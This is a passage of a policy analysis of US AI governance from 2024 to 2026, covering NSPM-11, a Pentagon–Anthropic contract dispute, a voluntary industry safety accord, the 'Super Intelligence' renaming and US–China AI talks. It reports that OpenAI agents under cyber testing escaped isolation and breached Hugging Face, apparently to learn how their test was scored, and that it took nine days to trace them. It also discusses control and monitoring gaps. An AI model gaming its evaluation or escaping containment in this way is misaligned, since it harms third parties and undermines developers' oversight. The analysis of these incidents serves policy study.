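The framework barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Agencies also could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless trained staff oversaw the estimates and the agency had rigorously tested the system.

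A separate list of "high-impact" uses includes malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight in ways that risk unintended behaviour, or that lets it "spread autonomously". This is close to what researchers mean by loss of control. Biden's officials allowed agencies to use such software with safeguards, which agencies could waive, rather than banning it.

On 5 June 2026, three days after his order on frontier models, Trump signed NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework.

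| Subject | 2024 framework | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Bars removing the human from critical steps in a president's decision | No provision in the public text |
| Testing | Realistic tests before any high-impact use, and no use if the system falls short | Testing of AI across national security agencies, with standard methods due by 3 October |
| Responsibility | Clear human accountability, operator training and safeguards against overreliance on AI | Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use |
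| Autonomous weapons | Left to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 | Update of the directive due by 3 September, then a review every year |

With the nuclear provision gone, agencies no longer have the framework's explicit public ban, but this does not show that Trump intends to automate nuclear decisions. The Pentagon had made the same commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and the American and Chinese presidents affirmed human control over nuclear use in November 2024, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) notes. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may address the subject.

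In other respects NSPM-11 is clearer than any earlier document. It requires AI in national security agencies to be "steerable" and "controllable". Steerability means that people can shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. Controllability means that they can "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". These are close to the opposites of misalignment and loss of control, respectively. Trump told agencies to give priority to research on steerability and controllability, subject to available funding. The requirements apply to systems the agencies adopt, not to models that companies build and keep for their own use.

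Trump also required agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system that American forces depend on without the government's approval. This is reasonable because a unit in combat cannot rely on software that a supplier might switch off. But the developer may be the first to discover that a model is behaving deceptively, and suspending it may be the fastest remedy. The government could resolve this conflict by keeping its own means of shutting a system down and requiring suppliers to report problems immediately. The public text requires systems to be controllable but does not require such reports. It defines "AI incident response" to include unintentional malfunctions but never uses the term again, perhaps because the term appears in the classified annex.

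Two specialists, Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz, assessed the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that Biden had sent frontier-model testing through a civilian standards body, while Trump brings it in-house. This overstates the change, because NSM-25 already required agencies to evaluate any system they were considering for national security use, and the AI Safety Institute had no role in those decisions.

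Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found more continuity than change. He supported making commanders accountable for AI but questioned whether people would trust this White House to apply the principle. Accountability also has a practical limit, because punishing a commander for using a system does not help anyone stop it once it has escaped control.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

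Trump's clause on suppliers followed a dispute over who may set limits on military AI. According to Nguyen and Horowitz, Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions from its contract, on lethal autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's model for "all lawful purposes". It declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors.

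Only the restriction on autonomous weapons concerns human control, and in that case the military would give up control on purpose. Anthropic wanted its contract to keep its model out of these weapons, while the Pentagon wanted the law and its own policy to govern that use. The democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a president but not a software supplier. The argument for Anthropic's position is that a contract can restrain a government whose own rules are weak or easy to change. Directive 3000.09, for example, requires senior review of autonomous weapons but does not ban them.

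NSPM-11 requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House. The obvious target is a company that restricts military use. But read literally, the clause could also apply to a supplier that keeps delivering models nobody can control, because controllability is one of those policies.

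The revised directive matters more after this dispute because it would achieve some of what Anthropic wanted from its contract. Definitions are part of the difficulty. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wrote that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and called for an update. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was preparing to use more of these weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reported at the start of October that the new command is meant to address a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with technology.

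### The July breach and the government's response

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI reported in August that it discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents were being tested on cyber skills, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR judged that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test was scored.

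If METR is right, the agents were misaligned, meaning they pursued an aim their developer did not intend. Oversight also failed, because OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents as the likely attackers. The company could still act against them once it knew, so the loss of control was not lasting. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks. In another incident that year, AI agents gained access to an Australian government portal.

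Federal agencies responded unevenly. At the end of September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

The Pentagon tightened its rules on software written with AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that guidance in force since 8 September treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions. Teams must also record which models they used, so investigators can trace faults. MeriTalk presents the guidance as part of a wider modernisation of the department's software practices, not as a reaction to the breach. Human approval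 is a sensible precaution against both misaligned models and ordinary bugs, provided reviewers have time to read the code.

In mid-September, as calls for restraint grew, Trump rejected guardrails on AI, saying the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios. A president can order agencies to act, but only after somebody notices a problem, and in July even the developer was slow to notice one. His advisers had been more cautious in the Action Plan, which calls for monitoring "emerging and unforeseen risks". Later in September, the White House announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a voluntary accord with leading companies. None of these measures legally requires a developer to contain its agents during a test or to report an escape.

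### Why weapons and cyberattacks got more attention

One explanation is that the evidence was weaker. When Biden signed the 2023 order, loss of control was mostly a prediction about future systems, and evaluators had no agreed way to test for it. When IST commented on the institute's guidance, it still considered the study of colluding agents immature. Howard Lutnick's instruction that CAISI concentrate on "demonstrable risks" fits this explanation. Officials need something to count when they write a threshold into a rule, and attempts at deception are hard to count because successful ones go unnoticed.

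But the evidence on AI and biological weapons was also thin when the White House issued its conditions on buying synthetic DNA in 2024. Those conditions were easier to justify than a rule based entirely on a forecast, because they also protect against attackers who don't use AI. Still, officials gave biology its own reports, deadlines and experts despite the weak evidence. Weak evidence is also a poor reason to neglect research, since research is needed to produce better evidence.

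The other explanation is that loss of control fits badly with how security agencies think about threats. They look for an adversary with a motive and try to keep it from getting a weapon. The drafting history supports this explanation. The AI Safety Institute redefined evasion of control as help that a model gives to deceivers, Biden's memorandum made warnings depend on how someone could use a model, and the Action Plan called for checking foreign systems for malicious behaviour. Export controls, intelligence collection and better defences are less useful if the danger comes from an American company's own product. The government would have to restrict the company, which an administration seeking AI dominance has a strong reason to avoid.

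This second explanation accounts for more of the record, but governments also regulate aircraft and nuclear power stations, which involve no enemy, and Trump required controllability in military AI because American forces would suffer if their own systems failed. In each case, an agency is clearly responsible for the result. The Pentagon is responsible for its weapons, and health and cyber agencies already handled disease and hacking. No federal agency had the same responsibility for a private laboratory that loses track of its AI agents.

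The Hugging Face breach weakened the argument that evidence of misalignment is lacking, but officials may still focus on looking for intruders. Because the breach involved a break-in and a victim, they can treat it as a cyber incident without deciding what to do about misalignment. That approach would still miss a model that deceived its developer without breaking into anyone's computers.

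## The September 2026 accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House responded to the summer's AI breaches mainly by asking the companies to police themselves. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord on safety controls. The same day, Trump signed an order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in official use. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which has since agreed with the companies on dates for carrying out the accord.

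Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already warned about loss of control in mid-September and called on developers to pace their work on new models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, but Trump blamed "negative forces" for such concerns and had repeatedly called warnings about AI a hoax.

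Voters were more worried, and congressional elections were weeks away. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, 71 percent wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73 percent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. A voluntary accord let Trump respond to these concerns without regulating the companies.

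### Four layers of control

The signatories were Amodei, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The accord calls for four layers of oversight at each company:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and says the controls should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
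2. An internal team. Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator. This independent body assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. A board committee. Independent directors oversee the process, receive reports from the internal and external reviewers, and make sure the company acts on them.

In a case like the July attack on Hugging Face, the first layer should alert the developer that its agents are breaking into another company. The internal team and the auditor should check beforehand that this alarm works. If it fails anyway, the directors should make sure someone fixes it.

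National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* compares this arrangement to the independent testing that banks and listed companies use, on the principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. But the accord does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. It also creates no penalties, government certification or supervising agency.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In the text, which is more modest, the companies promise to meet regularly to develop standards and acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. They also say every company training and deploying frontier models should adopt the layers.

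Several executives attended the White House meeting without signing the accord, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD. Microsoft is the most notable non-signatory because it had agreed in May to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, evaluate its models.

### A new name for AI

Executive Order 14434 directs agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. A week earlier, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order does not require agencies to rewrite old regulations or contracts.

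Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm analysis, points out that the order changes no statute and places no duty on private companies. But on 8 October Trump wrote that the White House considers anyone who still says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", though he named no penalty.

For now, the new term covers everything that federal law already defines as AI, including programs that recommend films. In 2016, the Obama White House used "superintelligence" to mean machines far more capable than people, so officials who want to discuss that possibility now need a different term.

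The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence. The order does not specify whether the proposal must be public, and by early December there appeared to be no public sign that he had delivered it.

The definition could matter more than the name, because Kratsios had to consider whether it should replace the existing legal definition of AI. Trump asked for a definition that reflects the abilities of today's most advanced systems. If Congress adopted one throughout federal law, some statutes that now cover simple software, such as tenant-screening programs, might no longer apply to it. Neither Trump nor Kratsios can change a statute without Congress.

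### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the Force. Its other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump announced the Force as a way to keep America ahead in AI, but its first meeting, on 15 October, was largely about risk.

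Clayton described the division of work in an interview reported in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*:

| Work | Leader |
|---|---|
| Reporting and response, including ways for companies to warn the government of breaches and jailbreaks | Michael |
| Critical infrastructure | Kupor |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Ferguson |
| Carrying out the accord | Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director |
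| Study of risks | David Sacks |

The Force commissioned the risk study from PCAST, the president's council of science advisers, which Sacks co-chairs. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the study will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The June order on frontier models dealt only with cyber capabilities, so the study brings biology and control back into a White House review. Sacks is a contentious choice to lead it. He attacked "doomers" in the spring, so readers who worry about catastrophic risk may distrust a reassuring report from him, though a warning would carry unusual weight with the administration's supporters.

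Ferguson's committee is to coordinate the FTC, the Justice Department and other agencies. The Justice Department set up its own task force in November. Clayton said the government would act against wrongdoing through the FTC or the Justice Department, which means relying on existing laws.

The Force has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the period began with Trump's announcement, or 12 February if it began with the first meeting.

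The most consequential recommendation could be mandatory incident reporting. The White House said the first meeting had not covered new laws or rules, but two days later Clayton said the Force was considering such a requirement. He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI products that hack government or private websites.

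This is firmer than the accord, which contains no promise to tell the government about an incident. But even a mandatory rule would be limited, because a company can report only what it has noticed. OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. A reporting rule would therefore work best alongside the monitoring that the accord's first layer requires.

### The dates agreed in December

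On 3 December, administration officials met representatives of the signatories, with SpaceX attending for Musk's AI business. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates that the White House announced afterwards:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
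| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The dates make the accord easier to check, but they mostly concern setting up the system. The White House announced no date for a first audit report or for correcting any problems the auditors find. The companies "committed" to the minimum standards, but they only "will aim" to have their board committees meet on time.

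The order of the steps is also a little awkward. Companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and directors may hold their first review before the standards are in use. A board could then confirm that the company has a team, an auditor and a written process, but it would have little evidence of whether they work. Hiring the auditors first does let them point out weak standards before a company adopts them.

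### Who can check, and what happens if a company fails

After 31 December, reporters and researchers can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor and which one. They will find it much harder to learn whether the auditor saw enough of the company's systems to judge them soundly, because none of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings. Clayton's working group can ask for more, but the accord gives the government no right to inspect a company's controls.

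CAISI provides a partial outside check. Its agreements announced by May 2026 covered four of the six signatories, all except Meta and Nvidia. But CAISI tests what a model can do, while an auditor under the accord would examine whether the company would notice if the model did something it should not.

The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks it, but other laws could still apply. According to Arnold & Porter, regulators or private parties could bring claims for unfair or deceptive practices, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a listed company materially misled investors by departing from its promise.

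Such a case would be easier to bring over a specific promise than a vague one. If a company announced that it had hired an independent auditor and had not, the FTC could show that the statement was false. The FTC would find it harder to prove that a company with weak monitoring had failed to keep "robust" controls, because the accord sets no measure of robustness. The December dates are specific, so they matter legally as well as practically.

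It is unclear whether the FTC would bring a case. Ferguson, its chairman, would help decide, and he also sits on the body responsible for keeping the companies cooperative. But the agency was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so officials were at least willing to question them.

The accord may also affect companies that did not sign it. Arnold & Porter expects that customers could write the four layers into contracts, and that courts or insurers might treat them as the ordinary standard of care. After an accident, a developer without an outside auditor might then struggle to show that it had been careful.

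### Compared with the 2023 commitments

The accord resembles the promises that Biden obtained from AI companies in July 2023, which were also voluntary and also anticipated later regulation.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven at first, 16 by July 2024 | Six |
| Scope | In the July version, mainly new models more powerful than any on the market | Frontier models, in training and deployment |
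| Dangers named | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication, misuse of tools, bias and privacy | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, poor alignment, unintended hacking |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent experts help test models | An independent auditor assesses the company's controls |
| Publication | Reports on significant new models, and testing procedures | Not among the four layers |
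| Response to a problem | None specified | The company fixes it |

Five of the six signatories had also made the 2023 promises. The sixth, xAI, is a significant addition because it trains some of the largest models. Eleven of the earlier signatories, including Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign in 2026. Their older promises still stand, though they may have little effect.

The accord provides stronger verification than the 2023 promises. Outsiders could check those promises only against what the companies published, whereas an auditor inside a company can examine unpublished evidence. The accord also covers training, which matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any decision about public release. It calls for companies to fix the problems they find, but does not specify how serious a problem must be to delay a model.

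The accord is weaker on openness than the 2023 commitments, whose signatories promised public reports. Under the accord, the reports go to directors, who have a legal duty to the company and may prefer to keep bad news private. The accord's four layers also do not specifically mention the theft of model weights, where companies had shown the least evidence of keeping their earlier promises.

The list of dangers changed to reflect events since 2023. Hacking by a company's own models has replaced self-replication, which was mostly a laboratory concern in 2023. Both are forms of lost control, but a company that watches only for the kind of incident it has already had could miss a model that copies itself or misleads its testers. Auditors could read the general reference to alignment as covering these cases.

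### The argument over self-regulation

Supporters of the accord say it can adapt faster than a law. National Law Review notes that detailed technical rules may soon be outdated, and that developers know things about their systems that regulators do not. Trump's reason is more political. He thinks regulation would hold America back in its competition with China.

Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* makes the fullest case for the accord. The libertarian think tank argues that audits can find flaws in a company's procedures before anyone is harmed, and that companies can choose expert auditors without waiting for the government to license them. If something goes wrong, the audit record would help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident. Cato also thinks the accord can be enforced, because it expects the FTC to be able to punish companies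 that break their public promises.

The freedom to choose an auditor is also the accord's main weakness. A company will presumably pay the auditor it selects, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has the same conflict, but auditors of listed companies work to common standards under federal supervision. The AI companies still have to write their own standards, and because they are competitors, each may worry that a strict standard will slow it down more than its rivals.

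Cato objects instead that the accord sets out much of what companies should do but very little of what the government may do, so developers cannot tell when officials might step in or with what powers. This criticism is fair after June's sudden export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5. Cato also questions how long a voluntary arrangement can last.

Anthropic, one of the signatories, wants binding rules and has shared a draft bill with members of Congress, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would require large developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would register with the department and review each developer regularly. If they found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill, they would have 72 hours to tell the government, whereas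 an auditor under the accord reports to the company's board.

The bill would also let the government suspend a model, but only if officials foresaw harm in the near future that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. Anthropic has an obvious interest in these limits, having lost its best product for more than two weeks because of a letter. It would also benefit from a provision that overrides some state laws. Still, the draft addresses two gaps in the accord by giving evaluators someone outside the company to warn and giving the government a defined power to act.

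Congress had not passed this or any of the competing proposals by late November. Tam's *United States* describes several bipartisan bills that would require audits, incident reports or tests before deployment, and contrasts them with laws that states have already passed. California's law on frontier developers has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has made the accord's central idea compulsory by requiring annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. If that law survives the administration's campaign against state AI rules, the developers it covers will need an outside auditor whether or not they keep their promise to Trump.

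## US positions in international forums, 2023 to 2026

American companies build most of the leading frontier models, so an international agreement on catastrophic AI risk can achieve little without the United States. Between October 2023 and November 2024, Biden's officials joined non-binding agreements, several of which named biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as dangers. Trump's officials rejected any role for international bodies in governing AI, but in 2026 they opened talks with China about some of the same dangers.

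### What the Biden administration signed

On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the leaders of the G7 group of wealthy democracies endorsed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The code came out of talks begun at their Hiroshima summit that May. Two days later, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments issued a joint declaration. The table lists the main texts that governments agreed on while Biden was in office.

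| Text | Who agreed | Catastrophic risks named |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | G7 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, interference with critical infrastructure, self-replication |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including China, and the EU | "Catastrophic" harm, deliberate or unintentional, with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology |
| UN General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | All members, by consensus | None specifically |
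| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Chemical and biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | The United States and China | Loss of human control over the use of nuclear weapons |

The Hiroshima list of risks is close to the one American companies agreed to with the White House in July 2023. The G7 added the risks of models training other models and of a single event setting off a chain reaction that affects a whole city.

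The Bletchley Declaration addressed misalignment more directly than Biden's executive order had. It warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and China signed it. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test models before release. The US AI Safety Institute, which Vice President Kamala Harris announced in her London speech that week, later tested models before release with its British counterpart.

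American diplomats drafted the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in 2024, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. It covers only civilian AI and deals mainly with economic development, human rights and poorer countries' access to the technology. It refers to accidents and malicious actors in general terms. That wording was probably needed to reach consensus among 193 governments with very different interests in AI, few of which had a frontier developer in their country.

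At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, nine of them American, each promised to define the level at which a severe risk became intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. The White House commitments had included no such promise to act on test results. The companies set their own thresholds, and no government gained the power to enforce them.

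In November 2024, the Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network had ten members, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission. Some of them had already jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 model on its general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in different languages. These tests did not cover catastrophic abilities, but harmless subjects were a sensible way to check whether laboratories in different countries get the same result from the same model.

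### Biden's talks with China

Biden dealt with China separately on military AI. He and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and officials held the first round in May 2024, according to Fudan University. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, reports that the Americans called the discussions "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". No second round appears to have taken place before Biden left office.

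The main result of US-China diplomacy on AI came on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement required little of either country, since neither had announced plans to hand that decision to a machine, and it included no way to check compliance. But both governments published the same commitment on a specific catastrophic risk, which they have rarely done since.

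### Vance in Paris

The third summit in the series took place in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after Trump's inauguration. Its French hosts had already moved the emphasis from safety toward investment, jobs and public benefit. Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He then set out a policy of American dominance with four aims: to keep American AI the world's standard, avoid regulation that might kill the industry, keep AI free of ideological bias, and make it good for workers.

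Vance acknowledged that some safety concerns would remain, but the dangers he described came mainly from hostile governments that steal technology or use AI for censorship and surveillance. He did not discuss the risk that models could help terrorists make a pathogen or could escape their developers' control. He also urged governments to be suspicious when a large company asks for safety regulation. David Sacks later used a version of this argument against Anthropic.

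The United States then refused to sign the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which about 60 countries signed, including China. The refusal alone is weak evidence of American views on catastrophic risk, because the statement barely addressed the subject. Britain also refused, complaining that the statement did too little on national security. Trump's officials appear to have given no comparable explanation. Vance's speech is much better evidence of their views. In it, he treated regulation as a more immediate threat than AI itself.

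### The bioweapons proposal

On 23 September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by building an AI verification system "that everyone can trust", an offer that was hard to predict from the Paris speech. He said he hoped the UN would play a constructive role.

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection scheme. Verification is difficult because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much the same equipment. An AI system might help by comparing a country's declarations with its purchases, scientific publications and satellite images, and flagging inconsistencies. But governments would have to agree to share the data and decide what to do when the software flagged one of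 them. Trump did not explain how any of this would work. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no working system or detailed public design.

The day after Trump's speech, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The two positions are compatible because using AI to enforce a weapons treaty gives the UN no authority over AI developers.

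### Scientific advice and the India summit

The administration also opposed international bodies that only assess evidence. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI. The United States and Paraguay voted against.

The same month, the United States declined to endorse the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, after backing the first a year earlier. Governments commissioned the report at the Bletchley summit, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. It reviews the evidence on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and makes no policy recommendations. Endorsing it would therefore not have committed the administration to anything, which makes the refusal harder to explain as resistance to regulation.

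In December 2025, the network of safety institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out "safety", a word the American institute, CAISI, had dropped from its own name in June. CAISI stayed in the network, so the administration was willing to work with other governments on technical measurement.

At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that February, Kratsios again rejected global governance of AI and promoted American AI exports. Yet the United States signed the summit's declaration, along with China and more than 80 other countries. The signatories called for secure and trustworthy AI but made only voluntary commitments, mostly about spreading its benefits, and did not address particular catastrophic risks. The administration had refused to sign a fairly similar text in Paris a year earlier, but it could evidently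 accept a joint statement if it gave no one authority over American companies.

### The return to talks with China

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a month after Anthropic's announcement of Mythos made AI hacking an urgent subject in Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to government talks on AI. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first such dialogue under Trump.

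The US-China dialogue on AI took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN. Under Biden, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department had led the American delegation. Bessent had more influence with Trump than those officials' successors were likely to have, and he had dealt with the banks' fears about Mythos. Tying the dialogue to trade also meant that a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the talks on safety.

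Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators argued Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI, particularly after China formed partnerships with 28 countries in July. The administration's public position was that America was far ahead. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, mildly criticised the Chinese government for not publicly setting out clear objectives for the dialogue, which left the United States to propose much of the agenda.

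### Two accounts of the September agreement

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes both official texts, which differ little. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with its next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and scheduled the next exchange "in November 2026".

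The two governments disagreed more visibly over the name. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. China's foreign ministry replied that it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported, but it neither adopted the term nor contradicted Trump.

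Beijing also saw the dialogue as a possible step toward wider rules, while Washington treated it as a substitute for them. A Chinese spokesman called it an "important pathway" for global AI governance and said that the UN should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump had told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026)).

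Bessent described the dangers most clearly. Yeni Şafak reports that he expected future discussions to cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Trump's bioweapons proposal a year earlier concerned governments that might break a treaty, while Bessent was talking about terrorists and criminals, whom the two governments have more of a common interest in stopping.

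### How an incident channel could help

If AI agents being tested at an American company escaped and broke into a Chinese hospital network, Chinese investigators would see an attack coming from American computers and might conclude that the US government had ordered it. A Tsinghua CISS paper warns that, with so little trust between the major powers, governments could easily mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation. A quick message from Washington, with technical details to help the hospital stop the agents, could prevent retaliation.

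But Washington can send that message only if it knows what happened. OpenAI was slow to trace the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, and developers have no federal duty to report such an escape. China might also doubt the warning, because a government caught carrying out a deliberate cyberattack could blame a runaway agent. Both problems are reasons for the two governments to agree in advance on what evidence each would share, but neither has published rules for this.

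### "I would rather not integrate"

On 26 September, the day after Xi's visit ended, reporters asked Trump about working with China on AI. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he said, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He added that a country in the lead does not open its technology to its rival.

The remark makes joint rules with Xi unlikely, but it does not cancel the agreement, which obliges neither country to share models or limit what its companies build. A channel for warnings is useful even to countries that intend to compete as hard as they can, and it need not slow either of them down. An agreement to hold back dangerous models would, and Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" in the same conversation.

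Bessent took a similar line on 10 November, when he told an American audience that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. But he went further than the September text. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

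Such an exchange would have to stay fairly general. The American test of cyber ability is classified, and a detailed method for testing whether a model can attack a power grid could also help someone train a model to do so. The two governments could still compare how they contain agents during a test, which would reveal much less about offensive techniques.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of 2026 on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Trump told the leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" the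 day before.

Trump was less hostile to rules that governments make for themselves. He had recently told CBS he did not object to guardrails as long as they did not leave America second to China, World Journal reported in *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*. After meeting Xi, he said both leaders wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He did not say what those regulations would require.

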